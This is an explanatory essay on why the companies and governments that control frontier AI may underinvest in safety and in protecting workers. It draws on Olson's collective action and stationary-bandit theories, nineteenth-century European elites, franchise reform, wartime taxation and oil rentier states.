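# Why those who control AI may not protect the common future: elites, firm leaders and their incentives

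## Why leaders may neglect a shared future

A few companies build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time, and a few governments regulate those companies, buy from them and worry about rivals abroad. Together, these companies and governments will largely decide how much money and time go into preventing AI disasters. They will also have a large say in how much income and political influence people keep when AI takes over their work. Both kinds of protection require early sacrifices, such as a delayed product or a higher tax bill, while much of the benefit goes to other people, often years later. Those in control may therefore have too little incentive to provide them.

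Economists studied the general problem long before AI. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) asked when members of a group will contribute to something that benefits all of them. He later asked when a ruler will use his resources to benefit the people he lives off. His answers depend on how much of the benefit returns to whoever provides it, and how soon.

### Harm that leaders share and harm that they shift

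Some of the possible damage from AI would also fall on the people who cause it. If humans lost control of AI systems, a company founder's fortune would give little protection. A fair number of specialists take this shared risk seriously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, although about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

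Other harms, such as lost wages and lost political influence, are shifted mainly onto people with no say in the matter, and those who cause them may even profit. O'Neill and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, with a huge rise in profits for a few and less for most. O'Neill and colleagues blame the dangers to both safety and equality on a single source, an economy organised around growth, but the incentives differ in the two cases. Founders who would die in a catastrophe have a personal reason to prevent it under any economic system, but they have no such reason to look after the workers whose wages they save.

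Harm to other people can also become a problem for leaders, because those who suffer it sometimes fight back. Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, notes that the growth of nuclear power in the United States stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers who want political support therefore have their own reason to prevent disasters, even those that would hurt only strangers. Leicht also describes how the American dockworkers' union defeated a plan to automate ports that would have benefited everyone else, and he expects many more such fights once AI threatens office workers, who are richer and more numerous. He may be right, but the dockworkers were few, organised and concentrated in one trade. Olson's theory gives reason to doubt that millions of scattered employees could act together as easily.

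### Five causes of inaction

Leaders who fail to protect the common future may have interests that differ from the public's. An owner whose profits rise when software replaces clerks loses nothing when the clerks' wages fall. Leaders may also think only about the short term, like a chief executive who expects to leave in three years and gains little from a safeguard that takes fifteen to show benefits. They may fail to coordinate, as when each of five companies would accept a slower pace if the other four did, but none slows down alone. They may make promises that nobody can enforce, as when a company pledges to share its future profits and then grows powerful enough to refuse. Or they may hold mistaken beliefs. Directors who believe the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand, when it is one in ten, will spend too little on preventing it even if they care a great deal.

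These five causes call for different remedies. Better information corrects a mistaken belief but does nothing about an owner who profits from the harm. An enforceable agreement helps companies that would all rather slow down together. The nine cases below are tests of these explanations. They range from the European rulers who blocked railways to the AI companies' attempts to slow down in 2026, and include some in which powerful people did pay. A refusal to spend looks much the same from outside whatever its cause, so telling the causes apart requires evidence of what leaders knew at the time, what they stood to gain, and how long they expected to stay in their positions.

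### Why a worthwhile cost goes unpaid

Suppose that a piece of safety work would cost a company $10 billion and be worth $100 billion to society. The company would capture only 5% of that benefit, or $5 billion, because most of it would go to people who never pay the company for it. The company would therefore lose $5 billion by doing the work, so it does not do it, even though nobody involved is short-sighted or misinformed.

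Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* defines a collective good as one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from any of its members once somebody has provided it. Its general rule is that a member gains by providing the good alone only if the value that member receives is greater than the whole cost. Here the cost is 10% of the good's value to the group, so a company that receives 12% of that value would pay the whole $10 billion itself, but one that receives 5% would not.

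A member who does pay keeps spending until the last dollar brings the group 1/F dollars, where F is the member's share of the group's gain. At that point, the member's own part of the gain from that dollar has fallen to one dollar. A company with a 5% share needs a return to society of at least $20 per dollar spent, so it would not fund a safety measure that returned $19.

If twenty companies capture 5% each and split the bill equally, each pays $500 million and receives $5 billion. But a company that drops out still receives its $5 billion and saves the $500 million, while the other nineteen pay about $526 million each. This is a collective action problem because everyone gains if all contribute, but each company does better by leaving the cost to the others.

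In Olson's account, whether a group provides a collective good depends on its size and on how unequal its members are. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone, so the group will probably get it. In a "latent" group, such as the taxpayers of a large country, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone, so nobody has a reason to contribute or to react when others do not. In an "intermediate" group, no member would provide the good alone, but each can see what the others do, so a member may keep contributing for fear that the rest would stop. Olson considered the outcome in such groups indeterminate. The developers of frontier models seem to form an intermediate group, since they are few and watch one another closely.

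Small groups are better at providing shared goods for several reasons. Each member's share of the benefit is larger, a few members can more easily cover the cost between them, and the group is easier to organise. Inequality also helps, though the largest member then pays for what the smaller ones enjoy free. Olson thought this might explain why large countries carry a disproportionate part of the burden in alliances such as NATO. Even a small group usually provides less of the good than would be best for it, because each contributor ignores the benefit to the others. Olson's direct evidence on group size was thin. He cites a study of one large bank in which subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others 14, but this difference may have nothing to do with who bears the costs.

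Olson also distinguishes between "inclusive" and "exclusive" goods. A safety technique that anyone can copy is inclusive. Its benefit does not shrink when more companies use it, so the group welcomes newcomers and can tolerate a few who do not contribute. A higher price that rivals obtain by holding back output is exclusive, because whatever a holdout sells, the others lose. Agreements to secure an exclusive good usually need everyone to take part, so each member can demand special terms. An agreement to slow AI development is partly like this, since a company that carries on may take customers from those that pause.

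Olson thought latent groups could achieve their common goals only through what he called selective incentives, which reward or punish individual members according to whether they contribute. Examples include a fine for companies that skip safety work and a government contract open only to companies that do it.

Olson considered whether conviction could take the place of such incentives. He pointed out that, despite the force of patriotism, no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes. This is strong evidence about millions of people whose individual contributions are unnoticeable, but much weaker evidence about a handful of very rich founders, any one of whom could pay for a large safety programme out of conviction alone.

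In a footnote, Olson quotes an older version of the argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project fails if he does not do his part, but that a thousand people cannot. He attributed this partly to people's preference for the present over the remote, and he trusted government to overcome it because he thought magistrates have an immediate interest in the good of their subjects. His argument leaves open how much a person in charge cares about the remote future, and when rulers have the interest he credited them with.

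### Discounting and time in office

People generally value a dollar now more than a dollar later, if only because they could invest it in the meantime. A discount rate measures how much more. At an annual rate r, a dollar due in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today. A dollar due in 20 years is worth about 55 cents today at a rate of 3%, and about 15 cents at 10%.

The choice of discount rate can reverse a decision. Suppose the company in the earlier example would receive 20% of the $100 billion, or $20 billion, in 20 years. At a 3% rate, that is worth about $11 billion today, so the company pays the $10 billion. At 10%, it is worth about $3 billion, so the company declines.

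Not every such refusal is short-termism, which means giving up larger later value for smaller early gains beyond what a reasonable discount rate justifies. Money has other uses, and some distant projects are poor. The problem is clearer when the person deciding is unlikely to still hold the post when the benefits arrive. Suppose a leader discounts at 3% a year, has a one-in-ten chance of losing the post each year, and cares only about benefits that arrive while he holds it. The chance that he is still there after 20 years is about 12%. A dollar of benefit arriving then is worth about 55 cents today to the organisation at the same discount rate, but only about 7 cents to him. How far company executives behave like this is an empirical question, and the record of the banks before 2008 provides some relevant evidence.

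A leader's time in office also depends partly on what the leader does. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Government as economic actor* describes a self-interested government that wants both high taxes and a long tenure, but heavier taxes strengthen the opposition and shorten the government's time in power. The fear of losing power can therefore restrain a ruler. But a ruler who expects to fall whatever he does has good reason to take as much as he can before then.

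Leaders can also spend too little on prevention because they underestimate a risk. If a disaster would cost a company $200 billion and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $20 billion, so it is worth spending $10 billion to prevent it. A leader who believes the chance is 2% would calculate an expected loss of only $4 billion and decide not to spend the money.

### Bandits, rulers and encompassing interests

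In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) used a puzzle from China in the 1920s to explain when a ruler has an interest in the good of his subjects. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and kept an army that suppressed bandits, including White Wolf's band. Most people there apparently preferred the warlord to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits robbed them and left.

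Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce little, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, does better by taking only part of what people produce, as a regular tax. They then have a reason to work and save, and his revenue grows with their output. He can even gain by spending some of that revenue on order, roads or courts. Like a rancher who waters his cattle, he looks after people in order to get as much out of them as he can. Olson calls his stake an encompassing interest, meaning a share in total output large enough that its holder gains by raising the total.

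McGuire and Olson (1996) turned this into a formal model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, and Azfar and McGuire (2001) restate it compactly in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*. Let Y be total output, G the spending on public goods that raise output, and S the share of output that the ruler takes in tax. The ruler keeps S × Y − G. One more dollar of G costs him a dollar and brings him S times whatever it adds to output, so he stops spending when the last dollar adds 1/S dollars to output. If his share is one third, he stops when the last dollar adds three dollars. A government that cared only about its citizens, and could raise money without discouraging work, would keep spending until the last dollar added one dollar. The same rule applied to the company with a 5% share of the benefits from its safety work.

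An invented example shows how much the share matters. Suppose that spending G billion dollars adds 20 × √G billion to output.

| Ruler's share of output | What the last dollar must add | Spending ($ billion) | Added output ($ billion) | Gain after cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | $2 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 33⅓% | $3 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| 5% | $20 | 0.25 | 10 | 9.75 |

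A ruler with a one-third share spends a ninth of the ideal sum, yet society still gets more than half of the possible gain, because the first dollars do the most good. Olson made the same point about history, noting that civilisation advanced a long way under selfish autocrats even though they underspent on their subjects. This does not hold for goods that come only in one large piece. If a safeguard is useless until it is complete, a holder of a small share buys none of it.

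A ruling group also takes less for itself when it has a larger stake in the country's income. An autocrat raises taxes until a higher rate would bring in no more revenue. Suppose this happens at a rate of one third, where the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. The autocrat gains that dollar but loses a dollar of tax on the lost income, so he breaks even. A democratic majority that also earns a third of the country's market income would lose a further dollar in earnings, so it prefers a lower rate. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority with a large enough share of market income, which they call a "super-encompassing" interest, redistributes nothing to itself. The typical American lobby has a much smaller stake. Olson estimates that its members account for less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to keep seeking favours until they cost society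 at least a hundred times what its members gain.

Another government may not make up for what a self-interested ruler leaves undone. Azfar and McGuire modeled an autocrat alongside an elected local government that can tax the same people and spend the money on the same public goods. In their model, the local government chooses to do nothing. The autocrat has already set taxes so high that an extra local tax would destroy as much output as the public goods it funds would create, leaving citizens poorer by the amount of the tax. This result depends on both governments using the same kind of tax and supplying interchangeable goods, so a body with another source of money might well do better.

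This argument assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. If a mill worth $100 yields $8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to stay thirty more years collects $240 by letting it run, ignoring discounting. A ruler who expects to stay only five collects $40, so he gains more by seizing the mill. Without a future to consider, a stationary bandit acts like a roving one again. Olson thought this was why the old wish "long live the king" made sense, and why hereditary succession did too, since it gives a monarch some reason to care about the decades after his death.

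Even a patient ruler has trouble convincing his subjects that he is patient. He wants them to invest, so he promises never to confiscate what they build. But no judge in an autocracy can overrule the autocrat, and he may one day have both the power and a reason to break his word. This commitment problem hurts the ruler too, because wary subjects invest less and he collects less tax. In Olson's reading, England escaped it after 1689 because no group was strong enough to dominate the others, so each accepted a parliament, independent courts and a bill of rights as insurance against the rest. The groups could do this without becoming less selfish, but only because power was already divided among them.

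Generous public investment is poor evidence that a ruler cares about the public. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, later showed that a selfish autocrat may sometimes invest more in public goods than a benevolent government would, because his taxes damage the economy so badly that he spends to recover part of the loss. McGuire's model also has no time horizon and assumes that the ruler accurately predicts how citizens will respond to his decisions. Most importantly, it assumes that he keeps his position indefinitely, without effort or expense, whatever he builds. European monarchs deciding about railways could not count on keeping power so easily.

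## European elites during industrialisation

Some of Europe's nineteenth-century monarchs held back railways and factories, even though both were likely to raise the output these rulers taxed. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) attributes this to a "political replacement effect". A new technology may make a country richer but also make its ruler easier to overthrow, and a ruler who has lost power cannot tax the new wealth.

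Other economists had blamed such resistance on people whose incomes the new technology would destroy, such as a monopolist with an outdated product. Acemoglu and Robinson think the loss of power matters more. A group that still controls the state after industrialisation can tax the winners to cover its own losses, but if it has lost the state, it depends on the winners' promise to compensate it, and nothing forces them to keep that promise. Olson described the same commitment problem between a ruler and his subjects, but here the ruler cannot trust the other side.

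### When rulers block a new technology

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler decides whether to allow an innovation that costs nothing and multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1. His subjects then learn what it would cost to replace him and decide whether to do so. He takes a fixed share of output while in office and gets nothing afterwards.

The cost of replacing the ruler depends partly on luck. As a fraction of output, it is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of its average, which is μ if he has innovated and γ × μ if he has blocked the innovation. A higher μ means the ruler is more entrenched. The innovation removes more of his protection from being replaced when γ, which is at least 1, is higher.

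Any successor would innovate. Subjects whose ruler has already done so therefore gain no extra output by removing him, and they remove him only if the cost is negative, for instance because he is so incompetent that his departure is a gain in itself. Subjects whose ruler has blocked the innovation remove him whenever the cost is below α − 1, the extra output a successor would bring. His chance of survival is ½ + μ if he innovates and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Since innovation also makes his office worth α times as much, he allows it when

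α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Suppose the innovation raises output by 10%, so α is 1.1, and γ is 3. In the table below, 1.00 is the value of certain survival at today's output.

| Entrenchment (μ) | Survival if he innovates | Survival if he blocks | Value of innovating | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allows |
| 0.05 | 55% | 55% | 0.61 | 0.55 | Allows |
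| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allows |

A ruler with no entrenchment innovates because his subjects would probably replace him if he did not, while a fully entrenched ruler innovates because he keeps his throne either way. The ruler with entrenchment of 0.2 is safe as long as nothing changes, and innovating would mean accepting a 30% risk of losing everything for 10% more revenue. He does best by blocking the innovation, even though he looks indefinitely far ahead and knows exactly what it would do.

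The ruler would block innovation only if it weakened his position, which is the effect γ represents. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several reasons why it might. Industry may enrich a rival class, which can then use its money to win power. It may also make it harder to predict where unrest will occur. A ruler who knows which few regions are rebellious can station his troops there, but if factories might cause unrest anywhere, he has to spread the same troops thinly. Finally, a ruler who has survived so far is probably well suited to existing conditions, and he may lose that advantage when they change.

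In extensions of the model that bear on the historical cases, a ruler is more likely to block change if he also receives income that does not grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs, because he has more to lose and relatively less to gain. He is less likely to block it if the workforce is educated, since that makes industry more productive, or if there is a threat of invasion, since a backward country is easier to conquer and a conquered ruler also loses his throne.

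### Railways and factories in four countries

In 1800, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia had similar levels of industry per head. Acemoglu and Robinson use estimates that put them at 8, 7 and 6 on a scale where Britain's level in 1900 is 100. By 1913, the estimates were 85, 32 and 20.

In Austria, Emperor Francis I and his officials opposed large factories because they expected an industrial working class to carry revolutionary ideas. The historian Jerome Blum, quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, reports that Francis refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria got its first steam line only after his death in 1835, and the government did not promote industry vigorously until after the revolution of 1848.

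Nicholas I of Russia came to the throne in 1825 amid a failed revolt by army officers. According to historians cited by Acemoglu and Robinson, his government feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities, railways would let them move about, and schools would produce opponents of the monarchy. In both empires, nobles lived largely on rents from unfree or half-free peasants, and revolutionaries could easily confiscate the nobles' land.

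Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, built railways and freed the serfs, apparently because the defeat had shown how vulnerable a backward country was. Nicholas was probably right about the danger to the monarchy, because industry then brought the unrest he had feared, culminating in the revolution of 1905.

The British aristocracy had less to fear. The House of Lords protected its political position, many landowners had money in trade, and serfdom had disappeared long before. Landowners did little to bring about the industrial revolution, but they did not resist it, even though it reduced the value of their land. In Prussia, the landowning Junkers were at first suspicious of railways and opposed factories in the east. From the 1850s they allied themselves with industrialists, and later they used their share of power to get tariffs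 on imported grain. This fits the theory well, since the Junkers accepted industry once they could count on making up for their losses.

The railway record fits this account only partly. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one line under Nicholas, but a short railway from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and the long line to Moscow, which Nicholas ordered over some ministers' objections, opened in 1851. Francis allowed a horse-drawn railway between Linz and Budweis in the 1820s, and the Austrian state began its own railway programme in 1841, while Metternich, the chief minister most closely associated with the old order, was still in office. Economic historian David Good's *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire* (1984) describes Austrian growth as gradual and under way well before 1848, which leaves less stagnation to attribute to the emperor's fears.

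Spain and Italy also lagged, scoring 11 and 10 on the industrial scale in 1860 against Austria-Hungary's 11, yet Acemoglu and Robinson offer no evidence that rulers there blocked industrialisation. Nor do they measure how entrenched rulers were independently of what those rulers did. They class the British aristocracy as secure and the tsar as insecure, but someone who knew only that the tsar appointed every minister himself might well have guessed the opposite. They call their reading of the history speculative. There is good evidence that fear of revolution influenced Francis and Nicholas, but it is much harder to say how much that fear slowed their countries' growth.

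### Why the British elite shared the vote

Britain's rulers allowed industry to grow, and in 1832, 1867 and 1884 they gave the vote to more men, some of whom could be expected to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that if an elite frightened of revolution pays the poor to stay quiet instead of extending the vote, the payments may fail because everyone knows they will stop when the danger passes.

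This invented example follows the logic of their model. Suppose that a poor family would gain $30 a year if the state taxed the rich as heavily as it could, and $20 a year from a revolution, after allowing for the destruction. The family values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, so these permanent gains are worth $600 and $400 to it now. An elite that keeps power pays only in years when revolt threatens. If such years come one time in ten, the full $30 this year plus the expected later payments is worth about $87, which is less than $400, so the family prefers revolution. The elite can prevent it by giving the poor majority the vote, because the majority will then set taxes every year, which is worth $600 to the family. The vote works as a commitment device, a way of making a promise that is hard to break.

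If the threat returns in eight years out of ten, the same payments are worth about $486, and the family accepts them. A strong workers' movement can therefore reduce the elite's need to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck before it became a real democracy.

The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that an elite never takes the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the year after. Taking away people's votes may be harder than taking away a subsidy, but it is still possible. The second assumption is that the poor can act together, because rebels can deny the spoils to anyone who stayed at home. Olson would have doubted that this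 incentive is enough to mobilise millions of people.

British reformers talked about revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". However, politicians who want a bill passed have reason to exaggerate the danger of rejecting it. After the later reforms, the state did more for the poor. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Much else changed over those decades, so the reforms may not have caused these increases.

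### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) examines whether fear of revolution affected election results. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots against low wages and the machines that were replacing them. They burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent landowners threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing. The riots peaked that November, between two general elections. The second, in the spring of 1831, amounted to a referendum on Grey's reform bill, which his Whig party and a few Radicals supported and most Tories opposed.

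The timing and the people involved made this a useful test. The labourers could not vote and had no organised campaign for parliamentary reform, so local violence could frighten voters without simply reflecting how popular reform already was in the area.

Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, controlling for earlier support for the Whigs, the influence of local patrons, occupations and economic conditions. Each additional riot was associated with a reformers' share 0.47 percentage points higher. The share was 5.2 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots (at least 12 each) than in the quarter with the fewest (one or none).

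Across England, reformers increased their share of seats from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. By this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. That is about two fifths of the increase, though Aidt and Franck call it about half.

Riots may have broken out in places that were turning for or against reform for some other reason. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck predicted each constituency's exposure to the riots from its walking distance to Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they began before spreading along the roads. Local opinion could not affect that distance. They estimated a much larger effect this way, about 2.5 points per riot, which is enough to explain the entire rise in the reform vote. With a third method, they paired constituencies that had more than one nearby riot with similar ones that did not, and estimated an effect of around 14 points in the affected places.

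Several checks support a real effect. Nearby riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no detectable difference in 1831. The size of the effect is less certain, since the estimates per riot differ by a factor of five. Distance from Sevenoaks is also nearly a measure of where in England a place is. When Aidt and Franck controlled for latitude and longitude, distance predicted the riots too weakly to give a reliable estimate, although a test designed for weak predictors still found an effect.

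The election was also only one step towards the reform. The bill had already passed a Commons vote by 302 to 301 in March 1831. Aidt and Franck (2019) studied that vote in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and found that peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part, and that some members backed the bill because their own counties would gain seats. After the election, the House of Lords rejected the bill. It became law in June 1832, after further unrest in the towns and after the king had promised to create new lords if necessary. The Whig leaders had wanted a limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.

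The 1832 reform fits the commitment argument poorly. It roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but gave nothing to the farm labourers who had rioted. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, widening the vote without giving the poor a majority does not commit the elite to anything. The Swing study is good evidence that violence made voters more willing to accept reform, but little evidence that the reform guaranteed the rioters a share of future income. The 1867 act fits the argument better because it made working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

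### Reform for better public services

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, 2004) argues that elites may extend the vote even when nobody threatens them. Politicians who face a small electorate can win by giving jobs, contracts and favours to particular voters. As the electorate grows, there is less to give each voter, and policies that benefit everyone, such as clean water and sewers, become a better way to win. Members of the elite who receive few favours may therefore want more people to vote, even though their own votes will then count for less.

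Lizzeri and Persico think extending the vote became more attractive in Britain as crowded and unhealthy cities increased the value of public services. Parliament reformed city government in 1835, and local spending on public works grew over the following decades. Their account also fits better with Parliament's decision to make poor relief harsher in 1834, two years after it extended the vote. That decision is hard to explain if the elite had just committed itself to redistribution.

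The need for better services does not explain why so many constituencies changed sides within a few months in 1831. Cities had already been growing for decades, and much of the spending on water and sewers came after 1850. The two accounts are compatible, though, since some reformers may have wanted better government all along and the riots may have brought them the extra votes.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider whether elites extended the vote in the hope of winning elections. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli pushed through the 1867 reform after helping to defeat a more modest Liberal bill. But the reform increased the electorate by 145% in the boroughs and only 45% in the counties, where his party was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Disraeli seems to have had more success in limiting the damage to his party, because he wrote the bill himself and kept more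 seats for the counties than the Liberals would have.

### Conscription and taxes on the rich

In *Taxing the Rich*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2016) collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries over about two centuries. They found that countries did not generally raise these rates much after giving poor men the vote, and that high inequality did not reliably lead to high taxes on the rich. The main increase came with the First World War, and it was much larger in countries that raised mass armies for the war than in those that stayed out. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In France, it rose from 2% when the tax first took effect to 50% in 1920.

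Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to a change in what people thought was fair. The state was forcing young men, most of them not rich, to risk their lives, while owners of capital stayed at home and often profited from the war. Campaigners in Britain demanded that the government conscript wealth as well as men. They could then justify high taxes on the rich as compensation for an unequal sacrifice. This argument had been much weaker in peacetime. Scheve and Stasavage also connect the later decline in top tax rates to changes in military technology, which allowed states to fight without mass armies.

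The main criticism of the argument about conscription is that the war changed many other things at once. Governments needed enormous sums, trade unions grew, and the Russian Revolution of 1917 alarmed property owners. Germany and Sweden became full democracies at the end of the war, under what Acemoglu and Robinson regard as a threat of revolution. With only two world wars to study, researchers find it hard to separate the effect of conscription from the effects of these other changes. Thomas Piketty's *Capital and Ideology* (2020) gives more weight to the fear of communism and to political struggles over taxation that had begun before 1914.

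Scheve and Stasavage have a fair answer to the view that states taxed the rich heavily because war required money. Earlier wars were expensive too, but the income tax that helped pay for Britain's war against Napoleon took no more than 10% from even the richest. They have more trouble ruling out fear of revolt, because service in a mass army gives men a claim to fair treatment but also trains millions of them to use weapons. Sweden further complicates their account because it stayed neutral. Even so, the figures that Acemoglu and Robinson cite show government redistribution there rising sharply after 1920, once the country was democratic. But more redistribution doesn't have to mean higher top tax rates, since a state can pay for generous benefits with taxes on everyone.

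### Threat, need and gain

Francis and Nicholas held industry back because they feared their own subjects, while in Britain the same fear helped bring about reform in 1832. The elites may have responded differently because of how much power each expected to keep. British landowners could give the vote to other men of property and still dominate Parliament for decades, while the tsar had no obvious way to share a little of his power without risking the rest. Russia's rulers changed their minds about industry after the Crimean War because they needed an economy that could support a modern army, and governments taxed the rich after 1914 because they needed both money and soldiers. The prospect of gain best explains why the Junkers allied with industry and why members of Parliament whose counties stood to win seats supported reform.

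Some of these elites may also have cared about the public, but each episode can be explained without that. Ordinary people got schools, votes and a tax burden that fell more on the rich largely because they could riot and because the state needed them to work and fight. AI may weaken the influence people get from being needed, since a government with enough income from another source needs its people's work much less.

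## Oil states and the people they do not tax

Oil has given dozens of governments an income that depends very little on their citizens' work, which is why some writers compare it with AI. Political scientists call a state funded by such income rather than by taxes a rentier state, from "rent", the economist's term for what an owner earns from a scarce resource beyond the cost of using it. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) lists seven Arab states, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, where oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue.

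### What a ruler with oil can do without

Olson's stationary bandit looks after his subjects because he takes a share of what they produce. A ruler with oil has less reason to do so. An oil field employs few people, and foreign companies can supply the engineers, so he can fill his treasury without a large skilled workforce or many taxpayers. By McGuire and Olson's rule, if he taxes the rest of the economy at only 5%, he recovers another dollar spent on schools only if it adds at least $20 to output. If he collects no tax at all, he never recovers what he spends on schools, however much they would raise other people's incomes.

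An oil ruler also has less use for independent courts. A ruler who relies on taxes needs such courts to reassure everyone who might invest. An oil ruler mainly needs the trust of a few foreign companies, and he can offer them contracts that arbitrators abroad will enforce.

That leaves more money for the people who could remove him, such as generals, senior officials and the heads of powerful families. Ross describes several ways oil money may protect a government. Citizens who pay little tax may be less inclined to demand a say in how the government spends its money. The government can win over possible opponents with jobs and contracts, and can use its wealth to keep independent businesses and associations from forming. It can also spend more on soldiers and police to deal with anyone who still resists. Growth from oil may also fail to bring the education and specialised work that have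 helped people in other countries to organise.

The argument about taxes comes from the history of England and France, where kings had to bargain for revenue with the people whose wealth they wanted to tax. It may not apply everywhere. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led to demands for democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not asked for elections.

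### Why private favours can beat public goods

Selectorate theory explains more generally why some rulers neglect the public. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The "selectorate" is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship the coalition may be a few hundred officers and party officials, while in a democracy it is millions of voters.

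Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. He can build hospitals worth $500 to every citizen or hand the money to his supporters. If he depends on 1,000 people, each would get $1 million, so they would prefer the cash. If he depends on 5 million, each would get $200, so they would prefer the hospitals, and even an equally selfish leader would have reason to build them.

A small coalition is also cheap to keep when its members are easy to replace. Suppose the 1,000 supporters come from a selectorate of 100,000. A rival could promise them the whole $1 billion in his first year, or $1 million each. But once in power he would choose his own 1,000 people, so each defector would have only a 1% chance of being paid after that. If supporters value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and the rival would later pay the same rate as the present ruler, the ruler can keep each of them loyal for about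 $101,000 a year and have almost $900 million left. If the selectorate contained only 2,000 people, a defector would have a 50% chance of keeping his place, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about $182,000 a year.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later applied the theory to oil. A dictator who depends on taxes has to tolerate some public goods that also help his opponents, such as education and freedom to communicate, because people produce less without them. A dictator with oil can suppress them without losing much revenue.

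The theory fits the broad pattern that autocrats outlast democratic leaders and provide worse public services, but it is hard to test. Researchers cannot observe the size of a winning coalition directly, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated it from features of each political system, such as how openly it recruits leaders. These features overlap heavily with democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) argued that the book's method of separating coalition size from democracy had biased its results, and that much of the support for the theory disappeared when they corrected the method.

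### Testing whether oil holds back democracy

Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Ross tested whether fuel exports, as a share of national income, predicted a country's democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for each country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil dependence at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered the score by an estimated 1.5 points. Metals and ores had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them rather than to the state.

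The estimated harm was greater in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the same field would lower it by only 0.16 points.

Ross had weaker evidence about how oil hinders democracy. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes became more democratic, but that effect disappeared within two or three years. Controlling for those taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%, so most of the link between oil and dictatorship remained unexplained.

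Countries with oil may also differ from others in ways that control variables don't capture. Researchers can address this by comparing each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as its colonial history. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this comparison with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of their estimates pointed to a small benefit to democracy. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries one by one. Only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

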